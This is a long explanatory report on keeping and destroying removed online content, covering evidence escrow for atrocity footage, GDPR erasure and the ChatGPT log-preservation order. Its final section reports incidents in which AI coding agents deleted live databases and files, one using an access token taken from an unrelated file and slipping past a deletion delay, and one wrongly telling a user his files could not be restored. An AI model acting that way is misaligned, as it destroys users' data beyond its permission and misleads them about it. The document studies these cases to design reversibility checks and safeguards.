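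The request includes the suspected crime, the court's legal authority, the place and the dates, along with why the investigator can't get the footage elsewhere and how the court will protect it. The office places a hold the same day on everything that might match, before it considers whether to grant the request, because it can't recover files that expire during the review. It can later lift any hold that proves unjustified.

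Over the next three days, the office checks that the request is genuine by calling the court on a number it already has. This step is necessary because forged requests can work. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police.

Staff then search the index and find 2,600 videos from the city in the right week, of which 140 appear to show the hospital or the roads around it. They tell the investigator the numbers and dates but don't yet describe the contents.

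On day 10 a panel made up of a former judge, someone who knows Darfur and a privacy specialist considers the request. The panel approves the 140 videos, with their upload times and any camera data, and refuses the other 2,460 because that part of the request is too broad. It withholds the uploaders' names for now because some uploaders may be nurses or patients, though others are probably gunmen who filmed their own crimes. If a video shows that its uploader took part in the crimes, the investigator can ask for that account's details separately.

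The office normally tells uploaders when somebody has asked for their videos. In this case, a notice could warn a suspect or alert whoever now has a dead witness's phone. The panel postpones the notices for a year and records why. It must give new reasons to postpone them again.

The five holders receive the signed decision and a list of 140 file numbers on day 12. Each checks that the panel followed the rules. The two American holders decline because their lawyers think helping the court could breach US sanctions. The German, Canadian and Kenyan holders send their shares of the keys to those 140 files only, and the rest of the archive stays sealed.

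Staff open the files on a computer with no network connection and compare each file's hash with the hash recorded in its tombstone. One file doesn't match, so they fetch the second copy, which does. On day 15 the investigator receives exact copies with their hashes, timestamps and custody logs. The court has agreed not to pass the videos to any government for another purpose, but it may disclose them to the defence, as a fair trial requires. The escrow will count the request in its annual report without naming the case.

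The investigator has 30 days to appeal the refusal to a different panel. The other 2,460 videos stay on hold after that, until the court confirms that it no longer needs them.

A family looking for a missing relative needs much less than the court does. The office could compare a photograph with the footage it has indexed, ask the panel to open any likely match, and have a trained staff member tell the family what the footage shows. Nobody would have to release the video, which might also show other people's relatives being killed.

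Eighteen months later the ICC charges a commander, whose lawyers say he was across the city when the killings happened. They ask for any of the remaining 2,460 videos that might show him there, using the same form and going before the same kind of panel. The videos still exist because the hold stayed in force after the prosecution had obtained the ones it wanted.

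## When removed material has to be destroyed

The 2,600 videos in the El Fasher example were useful because somebody had kept them, but some of the people in them might not have wanted them kept. A nurse filmed running from the hospital did not agree to appear in the video, and nobody asked her whether it should stay in an archive for years.

### The case against keeping

A store of removed posts mainly benefits prosecutors, historians and the few victims whose cases reach a court. It puts everyone in the pictures at risk, and most of them have nothing to gain. Even the selector described earlier kept about twelve videos with no value as evidence for every one that was evidence.

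For some victims, the existence of a copy is itself harmful. If a man posts an intimate video of his former partner, far fewer people can watch it once it is moved from a public page into quarantine. But she still knows that strangers can open it, and she can't check whether they do.

Witnesses may be in physical danger. The killers in an execution may not know that a neighbour filmed them from a balcony until they see the video, and the camera angle can identify the flat even if no face appears.

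Access rules reduce these risks, but outsiders can get around the rules. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross found that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and the families looking for them. Governments can also pass data on. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had given their details to Myanmar, whose army had driven them out. The agency said the refugees had agreed to this, but most of those Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them about it.

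Courts can override a promise of secrecy too. Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep each sealed until the speaker died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the tapes for British police investigating a 1972 murder, and the college had to hand over part of the collection. It later offered to return recordings to any interviewee who asked.

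None of these organisations was careless about why it collected the data. Destroying it earlier would have protected people in all three cases. Few other measures would have, because a new government, a new owner or a judge can change any rule about access. This is a strong argument for destroying private material and footage that exposes a witness, but a much weaker one for destroying a video that killers posted themselves. The killers still have the original, so destroying the platform's copy protects hardly anyone and may leave a prosecutor without evidence.

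Some material is also illegal to hold. Almost nobody may possess child sexual abuse images, with narrow exceptions such as the reporting and one-year preservation that US law requires. An archive of war footage that finds such images has to report them, and it can't keep them just because they show a war crime. In Britain it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but people with a reasonable excuse, such as journalists and academic researchers, have a defence. An archive with copies in several countries has to comply with the possession laws of each one.

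### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. The ground most likely to apply to a removed post is that the organisation no longer needs the data for their original purpose. Others include unlawful handling of the data and the withdrawal of consent, if the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping them. Storing data counts as processing them, so hiding a post does not satisfy a valid request for erasure.

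A separate rule, storage limitation, applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for holding them requires. A platform can easily justify keeping a removed post until the appeal ends, but to keep it for ten more years it needs another purpose, more specific than the possibility that somebody may want the post one day.

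The right to erasure has five exceptions, one of which concerns public health. A platform holding war footage might try to use the other four:

- **Freedom of expression and information.** This is a weak reason to keep a file that the public can't see.
- **A legal obligation.** The obligation has to come from EU or national law, as the six-month duty for terrorist content does. An American court order does not qualify by itself.
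- **Legal claims.** This clearly helps if the uploader is suing the platform. It is doubtful for millions of files that might matter at some future trial, because every exception applies only as far as keeping the data is "necessary".
- **Archiving in the public interest.** The erasure must also be likely to make the archive's work impossible or seriously impair it.

The archiving exception suits atrocity footage best, but a platform probably can't claim it. The GDPR's preamble describes archives that have a legal duty to acquire and keep records of lasting public value, and a video platform has no such duty. The preamble also says that member states may provide for archiving about genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. An escrow holder given this role by national law would have a stronger claim to the exception than one relying on a company's own policy. It would still have to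 use data that don't identify anyone wherever such data would serve the archive's purpose.

The GDPR does not cover the dead, although individual countries may protect them. The victim of a filmed execution therefore has no right to erasure under it, but a bystander in the footage does. A living victim can sometimes ask for *restriction* instead of erasure. The organisation then keeps the data but can otherwise use them only with the victim's consent, for legal claims, to protect somebody else's rights or for an important public interest. This is close to a quarantine with a hold, and it suits someone who wants a file kept for a prosecution but seen by as few people as possible.

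The right belongs to people, not institutions, so the US-led coalition could not have used it to have its strike videos erased from YouTube's servers.

Organisations already find these rules hard to follow. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the board of European privacy regulators (EDPB), draws on replies from 764 organisations to questions from 32 authorities. Some organisations misused the exceptions to refuse requests. Others struggled to set retention periods or to erase data from backups, and some weakly anonymised data instead of deleting it. The EDPB is still considering whether to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups. A platform therefore needs to write down a purpose, a retention period and any exception it relies on for each class of removed material before it receives its first erasure request.

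### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT logs

In 2025 an American court required OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to keep data that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI normally purged a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all the output logs that it would normally have erased from then on (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. In January, Wang had refused a similar request but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats. By May, the company had not said whether it would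 do so without an order.

The publishers theorized that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete those chats. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had produced any evidence for this, and that it already kept tens of billions of other chats that the publishers could sample. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. The company also said that people confided in ChatGPT about illnesses and relationships because they could delete what they wrote. According to The Decoder, it also warned that keeping deleted chats longer would create new risks of a data breach.

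Users had little say. Slashdot reports that Wang refused to let one user intervene on behalf of his company because the company should have hired a lawyer. Wang also rejected a request from another user, Aidan Hunt, who said that he sometimes sent ChatGPT highly sensitive information and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang had already refused OpenAI's first request to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He called the publishers' theory a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

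The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of September 26, 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving new logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites, wherever the users were. The order gives no reason for the European exception, but the GDPR is the obvious explanation.

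OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the remaining store as "limited historical" data from April to September 2025. Only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, and only to meet legal obligations. Business customers with Enterprise or zero-retention contracts were never affected. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not hand the store to anyone "at this time".

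The publishers did obtain other chats, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. Wang ordered it to produce 20 million of them. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that the court thought anonymising the logs and restricting their use dealt with the privacy concerns. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million to a second group of plaintiffs, according to a December filing by OpenAI (2025). In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. A store that exists for one purpose can therefore end up serving several. But Wang refused to make the Times hand over its own AI logs, partly because reviewing more than 80,000 entries would have taken over 1,300 hours (Susskind, 2026).

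The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that deletions continued, and that OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted them. OpenAI had said in June 2025 that it was preserving the text of consumer chats. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the publishers' allegations that it had obstructed their search for evidence.

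The order was probably much broader than it needed to be, because sampling could have settled the question of whether deleted chats differed from the rest. The 99.994% figure allows at most 60 relevant chats per million deleted. If that were the rate among deleted chats and the rate among the others were 30 per million, a random million of each would usually show the difference. OpenAI proposed a comparison of this kind, and Wang adopted it two weeks after the order but left the order in force. The results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' motion.

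### Limiting the harm

A platform that has to keep a file can reduce the danger in several ways. The table lists what each method leaves exposed.

| Method | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with keys held elsewhere | Theft of the stored files | Anything that authorised staff open, and everything if a court can reach both the files and the keys |
| Destroying the key | Copies on old backups | Readable copies made earlier, and the encrypted file if somebody later breaks the cipher |
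| Blurred or masked copy | Recognition by casual viewers | Voices, clothes, places and whatever the software missed |
| Metadata only | Viewing of the images | Who posted, when and from where |
| Fixed expiry | Indefinite storage | Everything until the date, or longer if a court orders a hold |
| Erasure on request by people depicted | Storage against a person's wishes | Anyone who doesn't know that the file exists |

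Destroying an encryption key is a good way to deal with backups. A video may be on dozens of tapes, but erasing its 32-byte key makes every copy unreadable if the software encrypted the video before storing the first one. The keys need backups too, and these have to expire quickly. If the platform keeps key backups for 90 days, it can still recover the video for 90 days after erasing the original key. If five holders have shares of the key and any three can rebuild it, at least three must erase their shares, and nobody can prove that they did.

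This method also makes accidents worse. The keys to a million videos take up only 32 megabytes, so one faulty command could destroy the whole collection in seconds. Amazon's key-management service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and customers can cancel the deletion during that time. A platform should check for holds before erasing keys and require the same approval as for erasing videos.

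Masking can hide too little or too much. If software catches 99% of identifying details and each chat contains ten of them, nearly 10% of chats will keep at least one, or about 1.9 million in a set of 20 million. The first version of OpenAI's sample hid too much. According to the News Plaintiffs, an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat by the judge's estimate, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the parties had to finish gathering evidence. The publishers complained that it still masked some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for searching.

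A blurred video is similarly weak as evidence because the defence can't examine what the blur covers, so the platform still needs the sealed original. Keeping only metadata protects a victim's dignity but does less for a witness's safety, because a log-in time and an IP address may lead the police to the witness's home faster than the video would.

People who appear in a video need a way to ask for its destruction, but they first have to find out that it exists. The platform could search for them by face, though a permanent index of faces would be more dangerous than many of the videos. The photograph comparison suggested for families of the missing is safer, as long as the platform limits it to a particular place and time and then deletes the photograph and the face data. The platform also has to check who is asking, because a militia member could pose as a survivor to have evidence against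 the militia destroyed.

One survivor may want a video destroyed, while another survivor in the same video needs it to prove what happened to her brother. If the video is likely to be evidence, the platform can keep the original sealed and mask the first survivor in every working copy. Because this doesn't fully meet the first survivor's request, the platform should tell her so and explain how to complain to a regulator.

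### Sorting removed items

A platform can sort items by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Does a law, a court order or a hold require the platform to keep the item? If so, keep it sealed for that purpose only, and start again at question 2 when the duty ends.
2. Is it illegal to possess? If so, make any report the law requires and **destroy it now**.
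3. Did a private person delete something of their own? If so, **destroy it now**, after a short period in which they can change their mind.
4. Has somebody shown in it reported it as an intimate image, or made another valid request for erasure? If so, **destroy it now**, unless the victim wants it kept for a legal case or it may show a serious crime against anyone. A trained reviewer should decide those cases.
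5. Is it linked to a listed war or massacre, or does it seem to show a killing, torture or an attack on civilians? If so, **keep it for investigators**, with a date for review. Destroy it if it endangers a witness and adds little to what other archives hold.
6. For everything else, **keep it sealed with an expiry date** taken from the retention schedule.

Software can apply questions 1 and 6 by itself, but a classifier's prediction alone should never be enough to destroy an item under question 2 or 4. If nobody is available to decide, the item should stay sealed with an early expiry date. This leaves a victim exposed somewhat longer but gives a reviewer time to correct any mistake by the classifier.

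**A spam post** reaches question 6, and the platform destroys it in a batch when its short scheduled retention period ends. If a fraud investigator asks for it before then, a hold moves it back to question 1.

**An intimate image shared without consent** stops at question 4. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, but removal doesn't settle what happens to the stored file. The platform should use the reporting form to ask the victim whether she wants a sealed copy kept for the police. If she says no, the platform erases the file, its previews and its key, and keeps only a hash to block new uploads and a record of who posted the image and when. Erasing the file may make a later prosecution harder, so the platform has to explain this on the form before she chooses. If she says yes, the copy should have an expiry date, and she should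 be able to have it destroyed sooner unless a court has ordered otherwise.

The exception for serious crimes covers pictures such as those American soldiers took of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The pictures were degrading and taken without the prisoners' consent, but they were also evidence that helped convict some of the soldiers. A platform that automatically destroyed every such image would protect the prisoners, but it would also help protect the guards from prosecution.

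**An execution video** reaches question 5, and the platform keeps the original for investigators, with the decryption key held elsewhere. A gunman who appears in it may ask for erasure, since the GDPR protects suspects too. The platform has good grounds to refuse if an investigation is under way, but weaker grounds if not. A victim's family may also want the video destroyed. The platform should listen to them and could agree that nobody will watch it without a court's request, but one family shouldn't be able to force its destruction if it shows several victims. A request from a frightened witness who filmed it should count for more. Destroying the video may do little harm to a prosecution if four others show the same killing.

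**A user's own deleted diary entry** stops at question 3. The platform should destroy it, despite the tiny chance that it describes a crime, because its owner wrote it in private and chose to delete it. A 30-day undo period is long enough to catch most mistakes. A court order could still send the entry back to question 1, as happened to deleted ChatGPT conversations. The platform should then ask the court to limit the order to particular accounts and dates, tell the user unless the court forbids it, and destroy the entry when the order ends.

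## Agents that delete, overwrite or discard

The AI agents discussed here are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or changing databases. Unlike a moderation system, which deletes posts under rules written in advance, an agent may delete a file because that looks like a sensible next step halfway through an unrelated job. Agents usually work with their users' permissions, so they can destroy anything their users can.

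### What agents deleted in 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the company's system when it found login details that didn't match. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding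 bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, and the loss turned out to be temporary. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery, which took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data came back "apparently in full". Leib wrongly calls Cursor a Railway product, but Railway was only the host.

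Railway gives its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The agent's deletion had also cascaded to PocketOS's ordinary backups, which made them appear unavailable on screen. Railway doesn't say outright which copy it restored, but the agent's command had not erased that copy.

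In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) quotes the message he found when he returned, which said that Claude had accidentally deleted his final autumn syllabus and his notes from a 2023 class, and that nobody could restore them. However, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude got the files back through Dropbox, the file-syncing service. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

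Much less is known about the largest deletion. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a since-deleted Reddit post in which a developer said Claude Code had erased 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, but the copy contained a Windows directory junction, a folder entry that leads to another folder. Deleting everything inside a junction deletes the real files in that other folder. Neither article reports whether the developer recovered any files.

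A case from July is better documented. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command that sounds like a harmless comparison. The command needs a scratch database that it can wipe and rebuild, and the agent gave it the live one. The command reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared altogether because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

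A widely reported loss at the Swedish broadcaster TV4 doesn't belong on this list, because TV4 investigated and found human error, a failed backup and no AI, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. In October the newspaper *Aftonbladet* had cited unnamed sources who said an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, and Gil (2026) repeated the claim in English in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. TV4 had confirmed a technical breakdown on the first day but knew nothing about an agent, according to Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*.

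| Case | Lost at first | Came back | Where the surviving copy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Live database and its backups | Apparently everything | Railway's backups |
| Personal website, July | All 22 tables | Most of the content | Backups and other sources |
| Developer's project, September | 48,218 files | Not known | Not known |
| Baude, November | Syllabus and a year of lecture notes | The files | Dropbox |
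| Swedish TV series, October (human error) | The finished edit | Nothing, so editors are recutting it for 2027 | Only the raw footage survived |

### Whether copies out of reach explain the recoveries

In all three agent cases with a known outcome, the data was recovered from a copy that the agent had not destroyed. Nobody can restore a file without a copy, so these cases are less informative than two threads on Railway's customer forum, where people asked for a recovery like PocketOS's and did not get it.

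Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who posts as antjanlaban ran the same deletion command on the wrong volume. The thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), doesn't mention an agent. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway does keep off-site copies of every customer's data, it may have had one of this volume, but nothing in the thread shows that anyone looked for it. Crane's post, by contrast, had more than 6.8 million views.

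After the PocketOS recovery, a Railway customer who posts as docrocket-mad asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the database had deleted its tables. The accepted answer was that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume, and here the volume still existed but no longer contained the tables. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting it and was trying to reconstruct the tables from its internal log of changes.

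A copy that the agent can't reach is therefore necessary but not enough. Somebody has to be able and willing to retrieve it, and it has to cover the kind of damage that happened and be recent. Before Railway recovered the database, Crane had restored his three-month-old backup, which got his customers working again but without the last three months of bookings.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay, which previously applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, to those made through its API. This would have protected PocketOS, which noticed the deletion at once, but a volume deleted on a Friday evening would be unrecoverable by Monday morning.

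### Five classes of recovery

Before an agent acts, it or the software supervising it should check how hard a mistake would be to reverse. The reachability measures described earlier are attempts to calculate this. In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi propose that people assign each tool in advance to one of five classes of reversibility. The examples below are tools they tested, with the classes from their draft registry.

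| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing the changes waiting to go into a code repository | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Committing code | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
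| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes waiting to be committed | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Changing rows in a database | Never act alone |

Exact restoration (R1) has three conditions. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. Second, whoever is acting must already be able to restore that state without help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. If an agent publishes a witness's address for ten minutes, restoring the old page meets the first two conditions but doesn't protect the witness from anyone who saw the address.

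The second condition matters most in the year's incidents. A full copy of the PocketOS database existed, but only Railway's staff could restore it, so the deletion was R3 at best. Baude could restore his files from Dropbox, which made their deletion R1 for him, but it was R3 for Claude if Claude could not restore them.

A tool nobody has classified counts as R4. Operators can also write rules that lower a tool's class for particular forms of a command. Waghmare and Sufi say that such a rule should recognise a form known to be safe and not just look for dangerous words. For instance, a database query that begins with "select" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes. A rule that looked for words such as "delete" would also have passed the "migrate diff" command that emptied the website's database.

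Many tools already carry simpler labels, such as read-only or destructive, under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into the five classes for 481 tools and compared the results with their own registry. The classifications differed for 118 tools. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the standard labels could have gone ahead without approval that the registry required, and for 41 it would have had to ask for approval that the registry did not require.

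### Saving the old state and putting it back

*Prior-state capture* means saving whatever an action is about to change, and confirming that the save worked, before the action runs. It can move an action from R4 to R1. Under the scheme in *Can You Undo It?*, the operator has to write down what the capture saves, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. If the save fails, the action goes back to its original class. A saved file covers only changes to that file, not a payment or a change in who has access, even if the agent makes both in the same step.

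Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether a good capture is enough to undo an agent's work. They applied an agent's edit to a text file, sometimes had a colleague edit the file afterwards, and tried three ways of reversing the agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes.

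| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

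Each result was the same in all four test files. Restoring the whole file erased any work the colleague had done, even though the capture was perfect.

Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, had a similar problem. Git stores work as a chain of commits, and the usual undo steps back by one. If a colleague has added a commit after the agent's, the undo removes the colleague's commit from the chain and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on disk. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but did not restore Git's record that a merge was in progress, which contradicts the registry's R1 label for commits.

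The tests on SQLite, a small database that many apps use, produced the most worrying result. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checks only for that match would pass. The safer undo checked for new rows first and stopped when it found one.

The database's own rollback command could not undo a change to an existing row, because the change took effect immediately and there was nothing left to cancel. A reverse update worked if the old value had been saved. The researchers applied it only if the row still held the agent's value, so the undo did not overwrite later changes.

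These trials show ways an undo can fail but don't measure how often it does. The researchers chose the cases to probe particular claims, used made-up files, and had people edit one after another, so nobody wrote to a file during a restore. The registry's labels for its 536 tools are drafts. The only human reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor, who approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools he rated. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. The researchers don't treat this as a measure of accuracy, but it suggests that two organisations could read the same definitions quite differently.

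Capture is unlikely to save users many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and their rules would have required approval 1,904 times. With capture, that fell to 1,903. They counted capture only for additions to private files, which were rare in the recordings.

### Undoing a chain of actions

Capture can't undo an email that an agent has sent or a ticket it has bought. The agent can only take a *compensating action*, such as sending a correction or cancelling the ticket for a fee. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise these actions for long jobs. In what they called a saga, every step has a compensating step prepared for it, and if the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel, and finds that the conference is full, cancels the hotel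 and then the flight.

*POLAR* describes two recent systems that let language-model agents undo their work. SagaLLM prepares the compensating steps while planning the work. STRATUS divides repair work into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each and keeps a stack of the actions taken. If a severity score shows that the repair has gone badly, a separate undo agent undoes the actions in reverse order. Neither system checks whether its undo works until it needs it. POLAR looks for an undo path before each action and blocks the action if it finds none. It scores a path by its weakest step, so a single irreversible step reduces the path's score to zero. But the path is a hypothesis drawn from hand-written rules, and POLAR doesn't test it.

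The results are mixed. The POLAR researchers tested their method and a simplified version of SagaLLM's with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. With POLAR, the average task score was higher than without a safeguard in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. With the SagaLLM version, it was higher in 7. Most of the gains came from weaker models on the airline tasks. Either method lowered the shop score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, from 0.455 to about 0.21. The scores measure whether the agent finished the customer's task, so they reflect the drawbacks of caution much better than its benefits.

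A related problem is how much work an agent should undo when the user changes an instruction. Suppose an agent has booked a venue, hired a caterer and sent invitations with the menu, and then the user asks for a different caterer. Starting again would discard a venue booking that is still good. *Revisable by Design* proposes finding the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, then undoing it and everything after it. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, this gave results about as good as a full restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

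That study classifies creating a file as exactly reversible, because deleting the file undoes it. The SQLite trial shows that this holds only until somebody else puts work into the new file or table. An action can therefore stop being reversible before the agent finishes the job, and a label fixed when the tool was written won't reflect the change.

There is little research on agents that delete, overwrite or discard information compared with research on helping agents remember it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found much more work on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

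### Losses without a delete command

An agent can destroy data without explicitly deleting it. If it saves a new version of a report under the old name, the old text is gone unless another copy was kept. Closing a browser tab can also lose a half-written form. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this in three browsers, reopening the closed tab restored unsaved text in plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

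A repair can also overwrite data. Railway's documentation warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. Suppose an agent corrupts a customer list on Tuesday, staff keep adding orders, and on Friday somebody restores Monday's backup. This corrects the list but removes Wednesday's and Thursday's backups. Railway keeps the replaced volume, so the new orders still exist until somebody deletes it. An agent told to fix the database and then clear out unused volumes could destroy them.

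Logs are at risk whenever an agent has to free up space, because they are large and people rarely open them. They may also be the only record of what the agent did, other than its own explanation. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons and published its reply, a list of the rules it had broken, as a confession. But a language model wrote that list afterwards in answer to a question. The request that reached Railway's servers is much better evidence, since it shows which volume the agent deleted and that it used a valid token. Baude's case is a warning against relying on what an agent says can still be recovered.

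Summaries cause a less visible loss. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software replaces older parts of the agent's working record with a summary. Ding and colleagues point out that this can remove the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the summary does well on tests of overall recall.

For example, an agent spends an afternoon moving 312 files, and the summary records that it "moved superseded drafts to the archive folder". This is accurate, but nobody can reverse the moves without knowing each file's old and new locations. If the summary also leaves out the user's instruction not to touch the 2023 folder, the agent has no reason to avoid that folder.

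The remedy is to let the agent summarise for its own use while separate software writes every command, with its full details, to a log that the agent can add to but not change. Each summary should list the log entries it replaces. At 500 bytes an entry, a million actions take up half a gigabyte, so space is no reason to trim the log, though privacy may be. If someone has a right to have their data erased, the operator has to remove it from the log and the summaries as well as from the original file.

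### A cleanup task from start to finish

Suppose a small human rights group asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive that holds 40,000 files. The agent suggests deleting 12,400 files that take up 300 gigabytes: 9,000 duplicates, 3,000 temporary files and 400 old drafts. It also suggests deleting a folder called "test copy".

**Classify.** Software outside the agent checks where each path leads. "Test copy" is a junction to the group's live case files, so it comes off the list. The software also checks that one copy of every duplicated file will remain, because two identical videos can each be listed as the other's duplicate. Deleting the drafts would be R4 without a saved copy, but it is R1 if there is one the agent can restore.

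A backup service with its own account copies the 12,400 files to a different drive, along with their locations, dates and permissions. It then compares each copy's hash with the original's. Any file that fails the check stays where it is. The agent can read the copies but can't change or delete them. Even at $20 per terabyte per month, storing the copies for a month costs only $6.

The agent sends its deletions to a small program that carries them out in batches of 500. Just before deleting a file, the program checks that it still matches the saved copy, and skips it if a colleague has edited it since. After each batch, the program counts the missing files and stops if any weren't on the list. The agent in the September incident was deleting about 470 files a second, so a check after every 500 files would have stopped it after about one second.

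The group has to enforce this through permissions. If the agent can also run an ordinary delete command, it can bypass the arrangement, as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay by using an older interface. Written instructions not to run destructive commands didn't stop Crane's agent.

**Verify.** A program other than the agent then checks that the listed files are gone and that the remaining 27,600 are still there and unchanged, apart from colleagues' edits in the meantime. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for agents that operate ordinary apps. The user states what should change and what must stay the same, and a separate verifier checks both. If a colleague changes something while the agent is working, the system reports the conflict to the user instead of overwriting the change. In tests on 36 tasks, it kept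 to such conditions better than conventional agents but used more computing. It checks only what is visible on the screen, so it would miss a file that disappeared from a closed folder. For a cleanup, comparing a full list of files and hashes is more reliable.

After 30 days, another program checks for holds, erases the copies and leaves a tombstone for each file. Suppose that on day 9 a colleague asks for one of the drafts but has already started a new document with the same name. The service restores the draft next to the new document under a different name, and the colleague combines the two.

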